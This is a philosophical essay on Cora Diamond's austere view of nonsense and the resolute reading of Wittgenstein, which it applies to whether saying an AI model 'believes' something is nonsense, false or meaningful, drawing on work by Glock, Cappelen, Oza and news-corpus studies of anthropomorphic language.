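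In each story, one half of the sentence keeps a familiar use and the other half gets a new one. Bogucki thinks that because either half could be changed, it is unclear which word makes the sentence nonsense as it stands. If we hear "Caesar" as the general's name, "prime number" seems to have no use, and if we hear "prime number" as a term of arithmetic, "Caesar" seems to have none. In the sentence about Scott, only "runcible" could be the source of the nonsense.

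Breaking a rule about types of words is therefore not enough to produce nonsense. "Trieste is no Vienna" uses a name as a description, and everyone understands it. Breaking such a rule is not necessary either, since the sentence with "runcible" is nonsense even though the word fits its grammar. But a sentence doesn't have a sense just because someone could give it one. Diamond's account conflicts with Prior and Quine's view that Carnap's sentence is false, and with Magidor's argument that category mistakes are already meaningful.

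The austere view is hardest to accept when a speaker refuses both repairs and seems to settle what his words mean by insisting, "I mean the Roman general, and I mean 'prime number' as in arithmetic." Diamond's view implies that this settles only what he would mean by the words in other sentences, or perhaps what he is picturing. Unless he can tell us what he is saying about the general, he has not yet used the words with those meanings in this sentence. Someone convinced by Magidor's argument from compositionality will reply that the rules for "Caesar is a Roman" and "5 is a prime number" already determine what the speaker is saying. The context principle alone doesn't answer this reply, because it implies that the words lack meaning here only if the sentence says nothing, which is the point in dispute.

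### The resolute reading of the *Tractatus*

The austere view became well known through a dispute about how to read the *Tractatus*. Near the end of the book, Wittgenstein writes that anyone who understands him eventually recognizes his propositions as nonsensical, after using them as steps, and must then throw away the ladder. This is puzzling because the book has until then seemed to present a theory of language and the world. Conant (2000), in *Elucidation and Nonsense in Frege and Early Wittgenstein*, approaches the passage through what Wittgenstein took from Frege.

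Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach, Hacker and others hold the standard reading, on which Wittgenstein's nonsense conveys truths that no sentence can state. Anscombe wrote of things that "would be true if they could be said". One of Wittgenstein's examples is "There are objects". "There are books" makes sense because "book" describes some things and not others, but on Wittgenstein's account "object" is not a descriptive word of this kind, so we cannot use it in the same way. Standard readers think the failed sentence still gives us an insight into what it is to be an object. Hacker calls such sentences illuminating nonsense, as opposed to the misleading nonsense of philosophers who do not notice that they have gone wrong.

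A nonsensical sentence can point to a particular unsayable truth only if its words have meanings that indicate which truth it is. On the austere view, unlike the substantial view, the words have no such meanings. If nobody has given "objects" a meaning in "There are objects", the sentence cannot hint at anything about objects, just as "There are runcibles" does not hint at a truth about runcibles.

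Diamond accused readers of "chickening out" if they admit that the *Tractatus* is nonsense but still think it shows us something about reality. As *On a tension in Diamond's account of tractarian nonsense* explains, she thinks that the idea of showing what cannot be said is part of the ladder. Reid (1998), in *Wittgenstein's Ladder*, follows Diamond and James Conant in holding that, according to the *Tractatus*, it is unintelligible to call something true but impossible to state. Warren Goldfarb seems to have been the first to call this reading "resolute", in 1997.

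Resolute readers also deny that the *Tractatus* contains a theory of meaning for identifying nonsense. Anyone who stated such a theory would have to use sentences that are nonsense by its own standard. In a later essay Diamond questions the common assumption that Wittgenstein condemns sentences in the *Tractatus* because of their type, for instance because they neither report how things are nor belong to logic or mathematics. She objects elsewhere that condemning philosophical sentences in "one fell swoop" doesn't undo the impression that they make sense. To undo it, a reader has to work through particular sentences and find the word whose meaning nobody has settled.

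### Did Wittgenstein hold this view?

There is good evidence that Wittgenstein held this view at least some of the time. In the *Tractatus*, he writes that "Socrates is identical" says nothing because we have given "identical" no meaning as an adjective. He does not say that Socrates is the wrong type of thing to be identical. In the 1914 notes, he says that "Plato Socrates" seems as if it might mean something because we know that "Plato" has a meaning elsewhere, while nobody would suspect this of "Abracadabra Socrates". In a lecture in October 1935, he compared "I feel Smith's toothache" with a sentence containing "abracadabra". He told his students that the task was to show that the two cases of nonsense differ only in that we are inclined to say the one about the toothache and are puzzled by it. According to Bogucki, even Hacker concedes that the *Tractatus* never mentions violating logical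 syntax.

Hans-Johann Glock thinks that Wittgenstein recognized several kinds of nonsense, including nonsense that comes from combining meaningful words in forbidden ways. In *All Kinds of Nonsense* (2024, first published in 2004), Glock rejects the claim that Wittgenstein's conception of nonsense was austere throughout his career. Bogucki objects that Glock and Hacker rely mainly on texts from about 1929 to 1933, when Wittgenstein's views were changing constantly. But Glock also argues from the later philosophy, where Wittgenstein often explains a word's meaning as its use in the language. That use is an established practice with rules, not what the word does in one sentence. If so, a word can keep its meaning in a sentence that makes no sense.

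Whiting (2023), in *Wittgenstein's Later Nonsense*, accepts this account of meaning but not the conclusion Glock draws from it. He thinks that for Wittgenstein the rules for words are tied to the purposes the words serve. Suppose two people move chess pieces in the usual ways, but each aims only to remove the other's knights. They are not playing chess, so the rules of chess do not apply to their pieces. Similarly, when a person says "I am here" to someone sitting opposite who can see them clearly, the usual rules for those words may not apply. On this reading, nonsense always comes from something missing, as Diamond holds, but the missing thing is a point in speaking.

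Ian Proops sides with the standard readers and published a critique of the new readings in 2001. Bogucki thinks Conant and Edmund Dain have answered the problems that Proops's critique shares with Hacker's work. *What Might not be Nonsense* (1993) argues instead that the position Diamond attributes to Wittgenstein is incoherent. If that is right, Diamond may have misread Wittgenstein, or Wittgenstein may have been mistaken.

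Whether the austere view is true doesn't depend on whether Wittgenstein held it, and Whiting says he is asking only what Wittgenstein thought. The passages from 1914 and 1935 are strong evidence that Wittgenstein sometimes explained nonsense as Diamond does, but weaker evidence that he never explained it in any other way.

### Words in lists and dictionaries

Glock also thinks that the austere view is false. He starts from a list of irregular verbs: "to abide", "to arise", "to awake". None of them is part of a sentence, yet it seems obvious that each has a meaning. Similarly, a dictionary entry gives the meaning of the word at its head, so that word must have a meaning although it stands alone. If words have meanings outside sentences, Diamond cannot use the context principle to show that "Caesar" has lost its meaning in Carnap's sentence.

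Bogucki replies that a list presents signs, each of which has several uses in English. For example, if a Mr Green looks unwell, "Green is green" describes him, whereas "Green is Green" says that he is himself. The verb "to be" is used differently in each sentence, and we can't tell from a list of verbs which use is meant. The dictionary entry for "nonsense" that Glock quotes covers meaningless language, absurd conduct and things of no value, and we can tell only from a sentence which of these a speaker has in mind. On Bogucki's version, the context principle is mainly about how we recognize the way a word is being used.

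This answers the argument from lists, but it makes the austere view less striking. English has rules for "prime number" whether or not anyone is using the phrase, so in one ordinary sense of "meaning" it has a meaning even after "Caesar is". The austere theorist can deny only that this meaning contributes anything there. Bogucki describes the remaining disagreement similarly, saying that Glock identifies a word's meaning by what it could contribute to a sentence, and Diamond by what it actually contributes. Both philosophers agree that the phrase has an established use and that Carnap's sentence is nonsense, but they explain differently why it is nonsense.

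Another objection is that we understand new sentences by first understanding their words, which seems impossible if the words have no meaning until the sentence does. Bogucki answers that this confuses two principles, since compositionality concerns what determines a sentence's meaning, not what a listener grasps first. He thinks we probably grasp the words and the sentence together. He adds that Glock, in reply to Magidor, holds that the rules of composition apply only if the whole sentence makes sense. That is close to Diamond's own idea that the rules work conditionally, so defenders of the substantial view can't easily object to it. *Wittgenstein, Contextualism, and Nonsense* (Dain 2008) also defends the austere view against Glock.

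Diamond says that she uses only the ordinary idea of not meaning anything at all. A critic can reply that people use the word "nonsense" much more widely. They apply it to silly behaviour and obvious falsehoods, and they enjoy nonsense poems that they can follow from line to line. A defender could treat "nonsense" as a technical term. Whiting, facing a similar worry about Wittgenstein, grants that "nonsense" covers a family of different things and asks only about the unintelligible ones. Either answer protects the austere view, but Diamond then has to admit that hers is only one of the ordinary ideas of nonsense.

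### How nonsense can seem to have a logic

Diamond compares philosophical nonsense to "piggly wiggle tiggle", and Conant calls it mere gibberish. McManus, who regards himself as a resolute reader, objects in *Austerity, Psychology, and the Intelligibility of Nonsense* (2014) that nobody can follow an argument made of gibberish, yet people do seem to follow the *Tractatus*. Some readers see how one remark appears to lead to the next, and others are lost. If every remark is as empty as "piggly wiggle tiggle", it is hard to say what the first group has grasped or how anyone could climb Wittgenstein's ladder.

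Resolute readers usually answer that the difference is psychological, in that philosophical nonsense, unlike gibberish, produces an illusion of sense. McManus finds this inadequate, because associations and feelings could explain why one remark makes us think of another, but not why the step between them seems correct. In *On the Austere Conception of Nonsense*, Bengtsson similarly argues that Conant's account makes the success of the *Tractatus* depend on a psychological process in the reader, although Conant insists that Wittgenstein follows Frege in separating philosophy from psychology.

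Diamond herself saw that we cannot describe a confused person's belief by repeating the nonsense, because "She believes that piggly wiggle tiggle" attributes no belief to anyone. If we list only the sounds the person is inclined to make, we leave out that she is under an illusion. Diamond proposed that we imaginatively enter into the confusion, treating the nonsense as if it were a sentence we understood. Roger White objected that there is no such thing as imagining "piggly wiggle" to make sense. McManus is less dismissive but thinks the proposal needs more detail.

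He takes some from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. When Alice says that she can see nobody on the road, the White King envies her eyesight. His Messenger later claims that nobody walks much faster than he does, and the King answers that this cannot be right, or Nobody would have arrived first. The King's conclusion would follow if "Nobody" were a name. We get the joke because we know how names and "nobody" each work, and can see that the King has confused them. His remarks are nonsense, but their apparent logic comes from sentences that make sense. Philosophers may make the same kind of mistake when they say that time flows and then ask where it flows to.

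McManus finds two ideas in Diamond and Conant. One is that a nonsensical sentence lacks sense, as gibberish does. The other is that the speaker wavers between two uses of a word without settling on either. He recommends the second idea and distrusts the comparison with gibberish. His version is still austere, because the sentence has no sense of its own and does not point to an unsayable truth. It also fits "Caesar is a prime number", where we hover between reading "Caesar" as the general's name and reading "prime number" as a term of arithmetic.

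Examples with so much logic in them may not be nonsense. White offered a note by the chess grandmaster David Bronstein, who had moved his bishop to the corner square h8 and wrote that j10 would have been even stronger. A chessboard has no square j10. Conant and Dain reply that we understand him because we can imagine a larger board, and McManus agrees. McManus disagrees with them about Wemmick, the clerk in *Great Expectations*, who says that the lawyer Jaggers is as deep as Australia and that if there were anything deeper, he would be it. Conant and Dain think this just tells us how deep Jaggers is. But someone in England who tries to picture a place deeper than Australia will go down through the earth and come out in the sky above Australia.

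McManus therefore asks whether we run into a conflict when we try to spell the sentence out. We do with the depth beyond Australia, but not with a larger chessboard. This test is more useful than asking whether a sentence feels meaningful, since an illusion of sense feels meaningful too. But it takes time, and its result depends on how far we spell the sentence out.

### Brave toasters and singing clocks

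Bogucki (2023), in *The Riddle of Understanding Nonsense*, points out that we also talk of understanding nonsensical sentences in fiction. David Cerbone takes fiction as evidence that some sentences fall between sense and nonsense. His first example in *Practically Nonsense* is a hammer, which a person can use to crack open a coconut but not to serve soup. "Henry served the soup with a hammer" is still meaningful, and an animator could draw the cook pounding the stove until the soup leaps from the pot into the bowls. Cerbone says that such pictures and descriptions have "cartoon sense", because we can represent what they show although it could not happen.

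Talk of brave toasters and singing clocks has cartoon sense, and so does talk of the mice that sing to Cinderella, an example Cerbone takes from one of Diamond's essays. "Caesar is a prime number" doesn't seem to have even cartoon sense. The best picture of it Cerbone can come up with is a numeral dressed as a Roman general.

Cerbone argues against what may seem a simpler view, that "The clock is singing" makes ordinary sense and is false of every real clock. He uses an argument Stanley Cavell made against Norman Malcolm, who had written that we have absolutely conclusive evidence that houses do not turn into flowers. Cavell objected that Malcolm was treating this as a possibility someone had investigated and ruled out, when we have no clear idea what the evidence would be, or what "house" and "grow" would mean in a world where it happened. Yet anyone watching a cartoon could recognize a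 house turning into a flower without having the words explained, whereas "my telephone's batting average" needs an explanation before it means anything.

Cerbone also cites a passage in the *Philosophical Investigations* where Wittgenstein asks whether saying that a pot talks is untrue or nonsensical. He replies that it is not so simple, and that even a nonsense poem is not nonsense in the way a baby's babble is. The passage is good evidence against the claim that the later Wittgenstein allowed only one kind of nonsense.

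It is weaker evidence against the austere view itself. A defender can say that "The clock is singing" makes sense as a description of a film, and that someone who says it about the clock on the kitchen wall either has said something false or has not yet made clear what would count as a clock's singing. Neither case requires a third category. Cerbone's best reply concerns the word "mice" in "The mice sang to Cinderella". The word seems to have its usual meaning, since we can see that the animals are mice and not squirrels, but a cartoon mouse is not a species of mouse. Cerbone admits that he goes back and forth about this, and he offers cartoon sense as an addition to the austere view, not a replacement. The example does suggest that the question of whether a word has its ordinary meaning in a sentence doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer.

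### Nonsense without a theory of meaning

Besides answering objections, Bogucki argues that the austere view is useful to people who have no interest in Wittgenstein. A defender of the substantial view needs an account of which words can meaningfully be combined, and this usually relies on a disputed theory of meaning. Carnap, for instance, tied his account of nonsense to verification by experience, much as Ayer did. When philosophers gave up that test of meaning, they also lost interest in nonsense. The austere theorist says only that some word lacks a meaning, and people with very different theories of meaning can agree about that.

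Bogucki draws support from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who in 2013 called for new work on nonsense and on how speakers can be under an illusion of thought. In Bogucki's own example, explorers call an island "Smogyrofsky" because they believe this is its local name, but the islanders made the word up to mock them, and it refers to nothing. The explorers' sentences about Smogyrofsky feel meaningful to them, but according to Bogucki they are nonsense, and only the word's history reveals this. The example is open to doubt, because explorers who keep using a word for an island may end up making it the island's name. "Madagascar" seems to have become an island's name through a mistake of this kind.

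On the austere view, then, we can't dismiss ethics, religion or metaphysics as nonsense all at once, because we have to examine what particular people do with particular words. Bogucki counts this as an advantage. It also makes an accusation of nonsense harder to support. The accuser has to identify a word that has no settled meaning in the sentence, and can't just point out that a general is not a number. A speaker who can explain what he means by the word has answered the accusation.

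## What Diamond's account implies for sentences about AI

If the austere view is right, the usual argument for calling "the assistant believes that Lyon is in France" nonsense fails. That argument is that only living or conscious beings believe things and the assistant is a computer program, so the words don't fit together. But if "believes" has its usual meaning here, the sentence means that the assistant is in the state people are in when they believe something, and if no program can be in that state, the sentence is false rather than nonsense. If "believes" doesn't have its usual meaning here, that meaning can't explain what has gone wrong.

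The critic can now only try to show that the speaker has given "believes" no meaning in this sentence. The speaker may also have given no meaning to "the assistant", if she hasn't decided whether she means the network, the deployed system or the character it presents. Both points depend on how she is using her words, so the critic has to ask her and can't settle them with facts about neural networks.

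### Asking for an explanation

Wawrzyniak (2024), in *How to understand 'nonsense'*, bases his account on this request. He advises philosophers to look at how we show that something is nonsense before asking what nonsense is. His view develops Diamond's, but he applies the word "nonsense" to utterances, which are sentences used on particular occasions, and holds that words keep their dictionary meanings in every context. Someone who says "London is south-east of here" at the North Pole, where every direction is south, hasn't told us anything until they explain what they mean, even though the sentence itself is fine.

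Wawrzyniak applies the method to "Caesar is a prime number". In a conversation about the letters in famous names, the speaker might mean that the number of letters in "Caesar" is prime. That makes sense but is false, because there are six. If the speaker insists that he means Caesar the man and "prime number" in its arithmetical sense, he has only repeated himself, and his utterance has no definite meaning unless he can add something. This verdict is always provisional, because he may later give a better explanation.

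The same method works for the assistant. Suppose Nina, who now knows that a language model wrote the railway company's reply, tells her colleague that the assistant believes Lyon is in France. He asks what would make that true.

"If you ask it which country Lyon is in, it will say France," she says, "and if you ask whether the train from Lyon to Paris crosses a border, it will say no." These predictions give her sentence a sense. Her colleague can type in the questions, and if the assistant puts Lyon in Switzerland half the time, she was wrong. He may ask about a user who has told the assistant to play someone with strange ideas about geography, and she can reply that she means its answers when nobody has asked it to pretend. He may also object that a person can believe something and never say it, but that is an objection to her choice of word, and he can make it only because he has understood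 her.

Nina tries a second explanation: "Something inside it represents Lyon as being in France, and that's why it answers the way it does." Her colleague asks what it would be like for that something to be missing. She might say it would be missing if the system just copied the country from the company's timetable. Or she might say engineers should be able to find a pattern of activity in the network and change all the answers about Lyon together by altering it. Either reply gives the sentence a sense, and one that differs from the sense her first explanation gave it, since a system that copied from the timetable could pass the test for the first explanation and fail the test for the second.

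If she insists only that there must be *something* in there, she has not explained much. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses a person who writes "S" in a diary for a sensation that nobody else could understand. Asked why "S" stands for a sensation, the diarist might say only that he has *something*. Wittgenstein answers that "has" and "something" also belong to our common language. As Wawrzyniak reads these passages, Wittgenstein offers one way after another of understanding talk of a private language, and its defender accepts none of them. On this reading, the passages do not prove that such talk is defective.

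"No," Nina finally says, "I mean that it believes it literally, as I do." Her colleague points out that her own belief affects what she expects and does. She would be surprised to get off the train at Lyon and find everyone paying in Swiss francs, and she relies on the belief when she books a trip. He asks whether the assistant is like her in these ways. If she says yes, her sentence makes sense and may well be false. But suppose she says that it needn't be capable of surprise or anything else on his list. He suggests that she then means the answers, or the pattern of activity. She replies that she means more than that, because it *really* believes it.

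Nina is now close to a speaker in another of Wawrzyniak's examples, who says "Mark is gonic" and explains that "gonic" means gonic. When her colleague describes human belief, she appeals to the assistant's answers, and when he offers her the answers, she returns to "literally". This is the wavering between two uses that McManus finds in philosophical nonsense. The words "as I do" don't prevent it. Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as here when it is five o'clock here. "The same" doesn't help until we know what would count as a time of day on the sun. Similarly, Nina's third explanation has a sense only if she can say what would count as the assistant being in the same state as she is.

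### The critic has to explain himself too

Negating a senseless sentence doesn't give it a sense, so "Machines cannot believe anything" needs an explanation as much as Nina's sentence did. On her first explanation it is plainly false, because assistants answer questions about Lyon consistently. On her second, researchers can investigate whether it is true. If her colleague says that machines lack the consciousness that belief requires, both sentences have a sense, and he is disagreeing with her rather than accusing her of nonsense. If all he can say is that machines don't believe things "literally, as we do", he is wavering too.

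Words for mental failures can have a similar effect. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* objects to saying that a system "ignores" something, because this describes the system as a thing that could have paid attention. A critic who says that an assistant "doesn't really believe its own answers" may likewise be describing it as a thing that could have believed them.

He could instead mean "Machines cannot believe" as a remark about English, like a teacher's "You can't say 'less books'". The sentence would then mean that competent speakers don't apply "believe" to machines. This makes sense, but it is a claim about usage that could be false now or become false later.

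### What a charge of nonsense has to explain

Anyone who calls a sentence nonsense also has to explain why intelligent people thought they were saying something with it. According to Oza's *Nonsense*, philosophers can use an account of nonsense in criticism only if, on that account, people can engage with nonsense and nonsense does not express thoughts.

Oza's example of engagement is "Goodness is hexagonal". Anyone who thinks it makes sense will infer that something is hexagonal, not that something is square. People likewise conclude from Nina's sentence that something believes that Lyon is in France, not that something believes that Lyon is in Spain. They also learn something from the words "It is nonsense to say that the assistant believes that Lyon is in France" that they wouldn't learn if the part after "to say that" were in a language they couldn't read. Oza thinks Diamond's account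 can't explain this, because on Diamond's view "hexagonal" contributes nothing to the first sentence and so gives us no reason to draw one conclusion over the other. Wawrzyniak replies that the steps between these sentences aren't reasoning, and only look like it because the sentences are grammatical and contain ordinary words.

Oza proposes that we engage with nonsense through pretence. When children playing bank robbers treat newspapers as cash, real events determine what is true in the game, so if a child drops the newspapers, the robber has dropped the cash. Similarly, someone under an illusion of sense pretends that a string of words has a meaning and works out what it would imply.

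The other condition matters more for critics of AI talk. If a critic says he understands exactly what Nina means, he grants that she expressed a thought, and he can then call it false but not nonsensical or neither true nor false. This follows from Oza's view, taken from the philosopher Michael Dummett, that to assert something is to rule out possibilities. If what Nina asserted fits no possible situation, she has ruled out every possibility, including the actual one, so what she said is false.

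He therefore has to maintain that Nina only seemed to have a thought. Cappelen (2013), in *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought*, argues that this can happen and that the person it happens to can't detect it by introspection. Illusions usually involve a false belief, and Cappelen says that the false belief here can be "That was a thought", about whatever had just gone through her mind. It doesn't have to be "I was thinking that the assistant believes that Lyon is in France", which would itself be nonsense if what follows "thinking that" is. Cappelen adds that plenty of real thoughts surround an illusory one. Nina really does think that Lyon is in France and that the assistant will say so, so her remark can be useful to her colleague even if the sentence is nonsense.

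Cappelen also describes what would count as evidence for the charge. A word may fail to mean anything because the person who introduced it never gave it a meaning, because its meaning was lost as speakers passed the word on, or because a speaker means by it "whatever people mean by it" when different groups mean different things. His main example is "intuition" in contemporary philosophy. Many philosophers who use the word don't intend its everyday meaning, can't say what else they mean, and rely on experts who disagree about its definition, clearest examples and purpose. He compares it to "turkey", which English speakers first applied to the guinea fowl, a bird that came to Western Europe through Turkey. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that while people were mixing up information about guinea fowl and the American bird, the word referred to neither.

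Perhaps "believes" is in a period like that when applied to AI systems. A user may pick up the word from a decision theorist who means a set of probabilities, an engineer who means a pattern in a network, and a friend who means what we mean when we talk about people. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) criticizes experts and developers for using personifying language and rarely warning that it could mislead people without technical knowledge. But Cappelen's diagnosis suits newer technical terms better, because it requires a speaker who leaves the meaning to others, and few people do that with "believes", which they have used since childhood.

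Cappelen admits that even his case against "intuition" needs far more evidence than his article gives, and he calls Carnap's plan of condemning whole subjects from an armchair "hopeless". A critic of a word needs to know how particular people use it, where they learned it and whom they rely on for its meaning, and an argument from the nature of machines provides none of that information.

### Has usage already given the sentence a sense?

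Nina's best defence may be that she doesn't need to explain what she meant. Her colleague wouldn't have asked for an explanation if she had said that the new station manager believes that Lyon is in France. Wawrzyniak distinguishes sentences that make sense only in special contexts, like the one about Caesar, from sentences that fail to make sense only in special contexts. If people already routinely apply mental words to AI systems, Nina's sentence may belong to the second group, and her colleague would have to explain why it fails to make sense in this context.

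Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds two predictions here. He thinks the use of words has changed. In Turing's day "machines can think" was close to a contradiction in terms, and a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary used "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of "machine". Now, Rapaport says, hardly anyone thinks that computers can't think simply because they are machines. But he thinks educated opinion has not yet changed in the same way, because experts still find that language models lack important features of intelligence.

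Rapaport describes two ways the words could have changed. First, a word for one kind of thing can come to cover a wider class. In Turing's 1936 paper, "computer" meant a person who calculates, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. "Think" could widen in the same way. Second, people may stop caring whether the word is accurate, as they have with "smartphone". If the word has widened, the sentence about the assistant has acquired a sense that a dictionary could record. If people have stopped caring about accuracy, it is less clear how they would explain the sentence if asked.

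Rapaport does not base his claim about usage on a survey, and the seminar Hullman recounted in January 2026 suggests that anyone who mentions a model's "beliefs" should still expect to be contradicted. Word counts from the news also suggest that mental language about AI is less common than its critics assume. A team led from Iowa State University searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "knows", "learns", "means", "needs" and "understands". Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that such pairs were infrequent, which Jeanine Aune, one of the team, called "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

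*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examined 18,032 articles about AI that 15 news outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Its methods included a dictionary of words that people associate with having a mind. Language models were the main subject of 9.2 percent of the articles. Of these, 45.5 percent presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, but only 8.8 percent did so in explicitly mental terms, or about 145 articles, which is 0.8 percent of the total.

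These figures are weak evidence against Turing's prediction. News articles go through editors, who often follow style guides, and the Iowa State researchers say they would like to study social media, where writers generally don't follow them. The second study also stops in 2024. And a combination of words can be rare without being unclear. Newspapers seldom report that a station manager believes that Lyon is in France, but readers would understand the sentence.

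We also can't learn from a count what the verb meant each time. "AI means fewer jobs" attributes no intention, and "AI needs electricity" attributes no desire. The Iowa State team found that many of the pairs that seemed to humanize the technology did not do so when read in context. Jo Mackiewicz, another member of the team, said that a computer can easily count the pairs but working out their meaning is harder. Wawrzyniak would expect this, since he holds that the question of sense arises about utterances.

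### Frequent use can still be confused

Even if the counts had been high, a critic could reply that many people can share a confusion. The philosophers Cappelen discusses use "intuition" constantly, and on his account this spreads the confusion, because each new speaker trusts the others. The critic would be right that frequent use alone doesn't give a word a meaning.

But critics of AI talk often fail to separate the complaint that it is misleading from the complaint that it is nonsense. Tech Policy Press calls words like "think" and "understand" misleading when people apply them to AI. A misleading remark leaves the listener with a false belief, for instance that the assistant checks its facts as a careful employee would. If Nina's sentence misleads by saying something false, it isn't nonsense. A critic can still make both complaints by using Cappelen's idea that real thoughts surround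 an illusory one. The sentence might say nothing while prompting listeners to form false beliefs. The critic then has to show that the sentence is empty as well as that the beliefs are false, and evidence that the beliefs are false is not evidence that the sentence is empty.

Whether a use of a word is confused depends on what speakers do with it, and in this respect "believes" differs from "intuition". Suppose a user says of an assistant with access to her calendar, "It believes the meeting is on Tuesday." She expects it to book the wrong train, so she corrects the date and stops saying that it believes this. A listener can follow her and could correct her if she made a mistake. Speakers may not agree on a definition of "believes" for such cases, but they largely agree on which belief to attribute and when to stop attributing it. "Goodness is hexagonal" has no comparable use, because the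 conclusions people draw from it don't help them predict anything.

This practice gives a sense to the user's remark about Tuesday, and to Nina's sentence when she uses it to say what the assistant will answer. But Nina also said that the assistant literally believes it, while denying that she meant its answers, the pattern in the network or any feature of her own believing. The practice doesn't explain what she meant by that, and a million people saying the same thing wouldn't explain it either.

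## The argument that only what behaves like a living being can believe

Instead of asking Nina for explanations, her colleague could argue from the meaning of the word "believes". We learn to apply the word to beings that talk, search for things and change their minds. If this connection with behaviour is part of its meaning, perhaps it makes no sense to say that something has a belief unless it can behave in such ways. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, who rejects this position, calls it the Nonsense View. It goes back to Wittgenstein, but its best-known defenders use it against the claim that brains believe things, not the claim that computers do.

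### Pots, flies and a thinking chair

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that we can say something has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". He is answering an imagined critic who accuses him of holding that there is no pain without pain-behaviour, and his answer is about what we can say. Someone who hides a headache is not a counterexample, because she is a human being and could have complained about it.

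The critic then mentions a fairy tale in which a pot sees and hears. Wittgenstein agrees that it does, "but it can also talk". The storyteller has given the pot enough human behaviour for "see" and "hear" to apply to it. Wittgenstein also admits that children say their dolls are in pain, but he calls this a secondary use of the word. To show how much this use depends on the ordinary one, he asks us to imagine people who ascribed pain only to lifeless things and pitied only dolls.

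His next example compares a stone with a fly. If we try to imagine a stone having sensations, he says, we might as well ascribe them to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold". In the Blue Book he had compared a thinking machine to a coloured number. Here he compares a stone to a number, and the fly differs from both because of how it moves.

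None of these remarks is about belief, and a fly's wriggling gives us no reason to say that it believes anything about Lyon. Some eighty remarks later, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He replies by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. He goes on to say that "A machine cannot think" is not an empirical statement, because we apply the word "thinks" only to human beings and to things that resemble them. He adds that we also apply it to dolls, and perhaps even to ghosts.

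Finally, Wittgenstein imagines someone saying that a chair is thinking to itself, and asks where. Is it thinking in one of its parts, or in the air around it? We don't feel we need to know where a person's silent thinking happens, but with the chair we do. He thinks this is because we want to know how the chair resembles a person, for instance where its head is.

He asks the speaker for a missing comparison, much as Wawrzyniak would, rather than citing a rule against applying "thinks" to furniture. If the speaker said that the chair creaks whenever a heavy guest approaches and that it shuffles to the table before dinner, we would begin to understand. The remarks can therefore be read as advice about what to ask a speaker, which would fit Diamond's view. The philosophers who built an argument on them read them more strictly, as setting a condition that a thing must meet before mental words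 can apply to it at all.

### The little man and the brain

In 1971, Anthony Kenny used Wittgenstein's remark about living human beings to criticize psychologists for the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects" (a predicate is what a sentence says of its subject). Suppose a scientist explains how Mary recognizes a face by saying that part of her brain recognizes it. We still have to explain how that part recognizes the face, and we seem to need a little man in her head who already has the ability we wanted to explain. Kenny called this the homunculus fallacy, from the Latin for "little man".

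The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made the complaint much more widely in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). According to a review of the book, they found Francis Crick writing that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker reply that it makes no sense to ascribe such attributes "to anything less than the animal as a whole".

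Bennett and Hacker mean that sentences ascribing beliefs to brains are nonsense, not that they are false. In their view, we must settle whether a sentence makes sense before we can ask whether it is true, and experiments can answer only the second question. They therefore hold that a brain scan could not show that brains believe things, just as a physicist's methods could not solve a problem in pure mathematics. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they compare the brain to the engines of an aeroplane, since the aeroplane flies and its engines do not. The comparison suits their claim that the whole animal does the thinking. It is less helpful for the claim about nonsense, because "The engines can fly without the aeroplane" seems to be merely false.

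Bennett and Hacker call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the logic of parts and wholes. Glock agrees that it is nonsense to say that a brain believes something, but in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* (2020) he argues that both words of the label are wrong. He objects to "fallacy" because a fallacy is an invalid argument, and a senseless sentence cannot even be the conclusion of one. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, concede that the error is strictly "not an argument but an illicit predication", though they think it leads people into invalid arguments.

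Glock concludes that saying a brain believes something is a category mistake rather than a confusion of a part with a whole. On his account, a brain is not even a candidate for believing. Bennett and Hacker themselves accept the sentence "Mary's hand hurts", so there is no general rule against applying a mental word to part of an animal. Wittgenstein's remark also excludes stones and pots, which aren't parts of animals, so confusing a part with a whole can't be what is wrong with saying that a stone believes something.

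### Glock's version of the argument

Calling something a category mistake does not explain why it is one. Glock therefore reconstructs the reasoning behind Bennett and Hacker's verdict in five steps:

1. The criterial premise: it makes sense to apply a mental word to a thing only if the thing can meet the criteria for that word.
2. The behavioural premise: the criteria for mental words are human behaviour, or behaviour like it, by the thing in question.
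3. The Wittgensteinian conclusion: it therefore makes sense to apply a mental word to a thing only if the thing can behave in a human or human-like way.
4. The differentialist premise: neither brains nor their parts can behave in a human-like way.
5. The nonsense conclusion: applying mental words to brains or their parts therefore makes no sense, and the resulting sentences are neither true nor false.

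The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion that it is nonsense to say an AI system believes something has to reject one of the three premises. The criterial premise uses "criterion" in a special sense, to mean evidence that counts because of what the words mean. Wittgenstein contrasts criteria with symptoms. A falling barometer is a symptom of rain, because we learned from experience that it tends to rain when the barometer falls. Getting wet under a dark sky is a criterion, because someone who did not see that it counts in favour of "It is raining" would not understand the sentence.

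The behavioural premise is about which evidence plays this role for mental words. We say that a child wants a biscuit because she reaches for it, and that she believes the tin is empty because she stops reaching. Glock explains this connection with what he calls the capacity approach, on which having a mind means having a range of abilities rather than containing a special thing or substance. Abilities show in behaviour. But Glock distinguishes having an ability from being in a condition to use it, so a person with a high fever who cannot answer questions about Lyon may still know where it is.

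### Is behaviour only evidence?

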